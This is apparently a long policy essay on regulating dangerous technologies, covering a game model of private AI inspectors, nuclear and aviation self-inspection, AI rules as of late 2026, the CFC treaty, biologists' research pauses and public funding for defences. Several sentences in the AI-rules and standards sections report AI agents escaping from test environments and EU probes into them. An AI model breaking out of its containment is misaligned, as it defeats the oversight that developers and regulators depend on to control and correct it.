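The model has 50 inspectors and 50 AI companies. Each inspector chooses to be careful, which costs 1 unit, or lax, which costs nothing. In the main example, a careful inspector catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. The companies can see which kind of inspector they have before they decide whether to cut corners. A company caught cutting corners must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, inspectors and companies copy their highest-earning peers.

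Under the first scheme, a bounty, the government pays an inspector 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Under the second, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays every inspector 1.2 units but takes the money back if the inspector misses something. Their formulas give these earnings:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful inspector | Bounty, lax inspector | Vigilant, careful inspector | Vigilant, lax inspector |
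|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the inspector is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At this bounty, a lax inspector always earns more than a careful one. Raising the bounty to 2 units would make careful inspection profitable while companies were unsafe, but companies would see the careful inspectors and start to act safely. The inspectors would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1 unit each. In the model, they give up careful inspection and companies become unsafe again.

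The vigilant payment rewards careful inspection when companies respond to it, which is when careful inspection does the most good. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of inspecting carefully. In the simulations, many inspectors became careful and unsafe behaviour fell. Some stayed lax, partly because lax inspectors earn more whenever companies behave well anyway.

A government inspector with the same 60% success rate stopped even more unsafe behaviour than the regulatory market did. But Bova and colleagues prefer the market, because the government inspector also punished risks that were worth taking under the model's assumptions. That preference depends on how much harm a disaster does and who suffers it. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. In one illustration, the average risk of disaster is 50%, yet inspection would still mostly be excessive because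 companies that skip precautions work four times as fast. That risk would be unacceptable if the disaster killed people outside the company. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to the public, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

The model also assumes that the government always finds out when an inspector misses something. If it found out only one time in five, the payment would have to be more than five times the extra cost of careful inspection, for the same reason that the $10m contract needs a $50m penalty. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own experts to watch the AI companies, and that their model leaves out collusion. So a regulatory market can't replace a capable government regulator.

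### Inspectors from other power stations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the whole American nuclear industry, because another accident at any plant might have closed every plant. In December the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who can recognise a badly run control room. It gives the plant a confidential rating. At an annual meeting with their peers, the chief executives hear how their plants compare. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

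In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by the early 2000s about 90%. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plant owners had their own reasons to keep the reactors running.

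Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent a harsh report to the board of the company that owned the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thinks INPO depends on the NRC's backing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at first had no outside inspections and hardly any penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined.

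Peers and regulators can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. INPO's evaluations had missed it, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

AI companies share a reputation too, but they would find it harder to copy INPO. In 1979 most nuclear operators had a regional monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would learn secrets that were very valuable to Google.

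### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA has to certify every new type of airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they dealt directly with the agency. Under the system that replaced this, Boeing managers chose and supervised them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them.

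Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and several of the FAA officials reviewing the aircraft didn't know. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Customers had made the problem worse. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed it. Drawing attention to MCAS could have led the FAA to require that training.

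In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed two days after that.

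In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of the Boeing engineers who responded said they had felt potential undue pressure while working on the FAA's behalf. An engineer who failed a product could lose far more than a contract, because his manager controlled his career. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with it.

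There is a reasonable case for delegation. The FAA relied on it for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone in the government. But INPO's visiting inspectors have comparable expertise in nuclear plants, and they don't work for the plant they inspect. Whoever inspects, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice when something important is missing from the paperwork.

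### Where AI rules stood in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself and order changes. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office can also make a company take a model off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $50bn a year, 3% would be $1.5bn.

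Companies that make the most capable models must also have outside experts test them and must report serious incidents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The European Commission may not have enough people to use its powers under the AI Act well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. In November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic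 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information. The law exempts some research, but lawyers disagree about how much, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the exemption covers tests of unreleased models, the EU would have trouble dealing with another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

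On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws to regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their records for ten years. They can also apply for a higher, voluntary status as state-approved "Independent Verification Organizations". Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing approved inspectors inside frontier AI companies.

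With these two laws, California has built the supply side of a regulatory market without the demand, because neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. An audit may help a company defend itself in court, which gives it a reason to buy one, but also to look for an auditor who will pass it. A separate law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Illinois's SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster covered in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), has audit provisions for frontier AI.

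The American federal government relies on self-policing. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. Unlike INPO, it does not yet have one set of standards, one inspection body and a government regulator that can shut operations down, although the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

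Congress may go further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Members of both parties support some compulsory safety rules for frontier AI. But Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

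### What critics say about rules

Opponents argue that rules protect the biggest companies. A $5m audit would take 0.01% of OpenAI's yearly revenue but half the revenue of a company that takes in $10m a year. There is evidence of this effect elsewhere. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that shortly after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market among those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. It is also suspicious that OpenAI supports compulsory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

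Exempting small companies removes much of this problem. If the rule covered only companies with revenue above $500m, the same audit would never cost more than 1% of revenue. The exemption works for frontier AI as long as the most capable models are very expensive to build. It would be a mistake for DNA synthesis, where a small supplier can fill a dangerous order as easily as a large one. It would also leave out people who cheaply remove the safeguards from a public AI model.

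Rules can also delay useful products, and people can die while they wait. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, occasionally blinding them, and its maker largely withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The American rules spared patients this harm, but also made them wait for other heart drugs of the same type that proved safe.

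Some of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the checks themselves. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, and the typical approval time fell from about two years to about one. The companies pay for the reviews but can't switch to another reviewer, so the agency doesn't have the private inspector's $10m problem in the same form, though it can still come to depend on the fees.

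The hardest objection to answer is that a government may write the wrong standard while a technology is young, as happened with the Comet's cabin. The EU has had a related difficulty with AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for those such as recruitment and to August 2028 for those such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards weren't ready; national authorities were also late.

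Hadfield and Clark would avoid this by having governments specify results and leaving the methods to inspectors. This approach suits harms that happen often enough to count. Nobody can measure whether a company has met a target of one catastrophe in a million years, so inspectors would have to measure something more common, such as how often AI agents break out of their test environments. A company could then learn to reduce that number without reducing the danger. Governments can limit the damage from a bad standard by giving it an expiry date and starting with duties that are useful under almost any standard, such as reporting accidents and letting inspectors in.

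### When checks exist only on paper

An inspection scheme in which everyone passes deserves suspicion. If one product in ten has a serious fault and inspectors catch 60% of those, about 6% of inspections should end in failure, and the chance of 50 passes in a row is less than 5%. Either the products are unusually safe or the inspectors are missing faults. The government can find out which by having a second team repeat a random sample of the inspections, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

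It is also a bad sign if companies that fail an inspection move to another inspector and pass, or if no inspector has ever lost its licence. Inspectors may complain privately about pressure long before an accident, as Boeing's engineers did, so regulators should ask them about it regularly and keep their names from their employers.

Other signs concern the regulator. If it keeps learning about accidents from newspapers, its reporting rules aren't working. If it can't repeat a company's tests without the company's help, it probably can't tell a good report from a bad one. And if companies move their riskiest work into a category that the rules exempt, such as internal research, the danger may grow there even as the inspected products get safer.

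## Agreements to hold back, and public money for defences

Early refrigerators used ammonia as a coolant, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Around 1930 manufacturers began switching to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are much less poisonous. Nielsen counts this as the market working well, because ammonia's danger was obvious and customers wanted something safer. But CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Customers couldn't see this happening, and no country could prevent it by inspecting only its own factories, because the gases spread around the world.

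### How the world gave up CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone. The gases last for decades, long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but companies kept using the gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

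Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Its original terms required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The members tightened the schedule as the evidence grew. Richer countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later had to stop exporting to them. Each new member therefore left the remaining outsiders with fewer countries to trade CFCs with. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

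DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, had argued for years that the evidence was too weak to justify new rules, but in 1986 it supported international limits. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was also thinning over populated areas, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had commercial reasons for this as well as scientific ones. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It had started looking for substitutes in the 1970s, so it could expect to do well in the new market. The substitutes cost several times as much, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. American manufacturers also feared that their government might act alone and leave foreign competitors free to carry on. Careful DNA suppliers support compulsory screening for much the same reason.

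The treaty has cut production of the gases it covers by about 99%. In 2022, scientists assessing the ozone layer for the UN expected it to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by around 2066. The treaty restricted only the gases that destroy ozone and let companies choose the replacements, contrary to Nielsen's claim that it required a switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many companies chose HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut HFCs too.

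### Conditions that the three technologies lack

| What helped with CFCs | Synthetic DNA | Nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the product | Partly, but laboratories can buy their own machines | No for nanomaterials; nobody makes self-copying machines yet | Yes for the best models and chips, but cheaper models follow |
| Those companies could sell a substitute | Yes, the same DNA with screening | Often for nanomaterials; fixed factories could replace self-copying machines | Only partly, because buyers want the most capable model |
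| Scientists could measure the harm | Not before an attack | Slowly for nanomaterials | Experts disagree widely |
| Outsiders could detect cheating | Yes, by placing test orders | Difficult in a small laboratory | Large data centres are visible, but what runs in them isn't |
| The world could survive some cheating | Usually, but one order might be enough | Yes for nanomaterials, perhaps not for self-copying machines | Disputed |

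The last two conditions mattered in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the violation because monitoring stations could measure the gas far from the factories, and the extra emissions did only limited damage in the meantime. An illegal genome or AI model, however, might leave no trace until somebody used it.

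DNA synthesis comes closest to meeting the conditions, because companies can keep selling nearly everything they sell now. AI companies would have to give up or delay the product their customers most want. A ban on self-copying machines would require little sacrifice, but it might have to work perfectly.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a similar pattern in other attempts to restrict technology. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective, but bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. He thinks countries succeeded in banning human reproductive cloning simply because demand was very low. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because software is easy to copy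 across borders.

A ban that some people evade can still be useful. Nielsen compares it to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also argues that public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive, without any law against them. So a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, and governments can reduce it.

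### Two pauses by biologists

Scientists have sometimes held back without a treaty. The Asilomar meeting, which Reynolds took as his model for nanotechnology, grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned in 1971. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put off the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

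In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The scientists agreed not to do some experiments at all, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted these terms in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

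The absence of an epidemic doesn't prove that the precautions prevented one, because most of the postponed experiments later looked fairly safe. But the scientists didn't know that in 1975, and finding out delayed their work only a little.

The scientists who met at Asilomar faced hardly any commercial demand, because nobody was selling a product made this way. But Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976 and joined a race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the rat insulin gene, used a gene carrier that the NIH hadn't yet approved. The next year a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain to meet the rules for human DNA, and the experiment failed. Genentech succeeded by building the gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently. The Asilomar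 system survived commercial pressure partly because it left companies a legal way to make the profitable product.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things normally build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

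They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support work with that aim, unless strong evidence showed that the danger wasn't real. Some of those making the request had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The request didn't cover individual mirror molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Commercial demand was weak here too. A mirror bacterium might produce such drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make small mirror molecules without one. The scientists thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, so it is too early to say whether their call has worked. Holding back will be harder with the intermediate steps. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help companies manufacture drugs, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell much closer.

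Both groups acted before anyone's income depended on the dangerous work. AI companies that discuss a joint slowdown already have tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue at stake.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have even more at stake. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a wider dialogue, which was due to meet by November.

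ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written accounts. Both describe an exchange of views about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still uses "AI".

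Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports Trump's claim that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms.

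Bessent was more specific but inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own target in a minor strike. China's state news agency was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of weapons.

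Outsiders can verify very little of this beyond the fact that the leaders met, and none of these accounts mentions inspections. Each government can test the incident channel by using it, but can't be sure the other would report an embarrassing accident. Nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for human approval, because the same aircraft can fly with different software.

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argues that bans on nanotechnology and AI are unlikely because both have so many good uses. He proposes giving international agencies the power to inspect, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries are using civilian nuclear power to hide weapons programmes. But he notes that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections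 in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. Persuading the United States and China to open their AI laboratories to inspectors would probably be at least as hard.

Limits on computer chips are easier to enforce than promises about software. Nielsen points out that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that competitors might need well over a decade to catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

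These rules resemble the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, but they give China a weaker reason to cooperate. A country could escape the CFC limits by joining the treaty. Washington hasn't offered to lift the chip limits if China makes its AI safer, and Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead.

### Why companies develop too few defences

If governments can't reliably stop a dangerous technology, they can prepare for its misuse. The market will pay for some of this preparation, but often far too little.

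Suppose a vaccine against a possible pandemic virus costs $1bn to develop. There is a 10% chance that the virus will spread, and the company would then sell $4bn worth of vaccine. Its expected sales are:

0.1 × $4bn = $400m

The company would lose $600m on average, even before paying to manufacture the vaccine, so it has no financial reason to develop it. But if the vaccine would avert $100bn of losses in a pandemic, its expected value to the public is:

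0.1 × $100bn = $10bn

That is ten times what it costs. A public payment of $600m would close the company's gap and leave the public far better off.

The government could instead promise to pay more if the virus appeared. The company would need $10bn of sales in a pandemic to break even, so the government would have to add $6bn to the $4bn. On average this also costs $600m. But the company would have to trust a future government to pay the extra $6bn during an emergency, when voters might call the payment profiteering.

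The vaccine's expected public value depends on the chance of a pandemic. If that chance were 1%, the value would be $1bn, no more than the vaccine costs to develop. Governments therefore have to guess how likely a disaster is, as they do when they tax dangerous activities or set insurance requirements.

Covid-19 suggests that the gap between private and public value can be large. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Other companies would then have had a stronger reason to prepare for the next pandemic. But higher prices could have kept the vaccine from people who couldn't afford it, which is a reason to pay companies with public money instead.

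### Project BioShield

In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6bn over ten years for Project BioShield, to buy medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks. Hardly anyone else would buy most of these products, so the government promised companies a customer before the products were ready.

Project BioShield's first big contract failed. A small Californian company, VaxGen, agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877m, but wouldn't be paid until it delivered. It had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created an agency, now called BARDA, that could pay companies in stages as they developed a product, since a promise to buy the finished product wasn't enough for a company that might run out of money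 before delivering it.

A later purchase did better. In 2007 the government ordered 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, meant for the many people who can't safely take the older ones. In 2019 American regulators approved it against both smallpox and mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the United States already had a working vaccine, and health workers gave more than a million doses. Two American studies estimated the protection from two doses at 66% and 86%.

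But the government had let nearly all its earlier doses expire while it waited for a longer-lasting version. Only about 2,400 doses were ready to use in the United States when the outbreak began, and many people who wanted the vaccine that summer had to wait. BioShield had solved the company's problem by giving it a customer, but the government also has to keep funding a stockpile through years when nobody seems to need it, and voters rarely notice that a vaccine has expired until there is an outbreak.

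### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a broader policy that he called differential technological development. He thought people probably could not prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how soon it arrived. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, for example, this would mean developing vaccines, drugs and sensors as early as possible and delaying new weapons.

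Sandberg gives an example of why the order matters. If people had invented vaccines before they began making long sea voyages, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. He also thinks it is worth speeding up the development of substitutes for dangerous technologies. The replacements for CFCs are an example, since the treaty would have been much harder to agree without them.

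Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published his own version, called "d/acc", in November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group great power and depend on the group using it wisely, so he prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority. He also thinks this message appeals more to AI developers than telling them to stop, because they can build something useful and make money from it.

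Nielsen admires the essay but objects that it never explains how to make safety more profitable. Unless somebody changes what companies earn, a developer who builds defences out of conscience may lose money on them. Buterin had found that people are happier to reward good projects than to penalise harmful ones. He once advised a scheme that used small donations from the public to decide how to divide a larger fund, and many people hated his proposal to let them also pay to reduce a project's share.

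Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the climate, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligent AI early, partly because it could help protect the world from nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that a defence.

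Work on defences can also help attackers. DNA companies need a list of dangerous sequences to screen their orders, but someone planning an attack could use the same list for ideas. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked on defences against anthrax at a US Army laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and some scientists still doubt that the evidence against him was conclusive.

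I think these objections limit the policy but don't defeat it. Nielsen accepts that it is often fairly clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with fire-resistant building materials. A government can therefore be fairly confident that buying a particular vaccine will reduce risk, but it should be much less confident when it funds a broad new field because somebody has labelled it defensive. Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly reconsider the label.

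### Surveillance as a safeguard

Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) discusses the much stronger surveillance that Bostrom described in 2019. Bostrom argued that if people discovered a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction, governments would have to catch anyone who began preparing to use it. As an extreme solution to this extreme danger, he imagined a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them.

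Nielsen warns that surveillance gives power to the people who watch. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used it to control citizens, and a government that introduced it to prevent epidemics could later use it against its opponents. Watchers may also fail to understand what they see. In the Second World War, German commanders underestimated how important Britain's radar stations were to its air defences and didn't do enough to destroy them.

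He still thinks it is worth asking whether a surveillance system could both prevent catastrophes and protect people's freedom. It would need limits like those democracies put on the police, such as search warrants and separate institutions that check one another.

DNA screening raises the same problem on a small scale. Members of the industry's consortium, the IGSC, keep records of every order for at least eight years. When Nielsen wrote in 2024, the consortium didn't require members to encrypt those records or ever delete them. Investigators could use the records to trace an outbreak, but a DNA company could also use them to study its customers' plans, and hackers could steal them.

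The SecureDNA project has built a prototype that screens DNA orders in encrypted form, without revealing to the screening service what the customer is making. Researchers have also proposed storing past orders in encrypted form. If a new virus appeared, investigators could check whether it matched any of them, and a third party could then unlock the matching order with a key that works like a search warrant. Customers would have good reason to insist that neither the police nor the DNA company hold that key.
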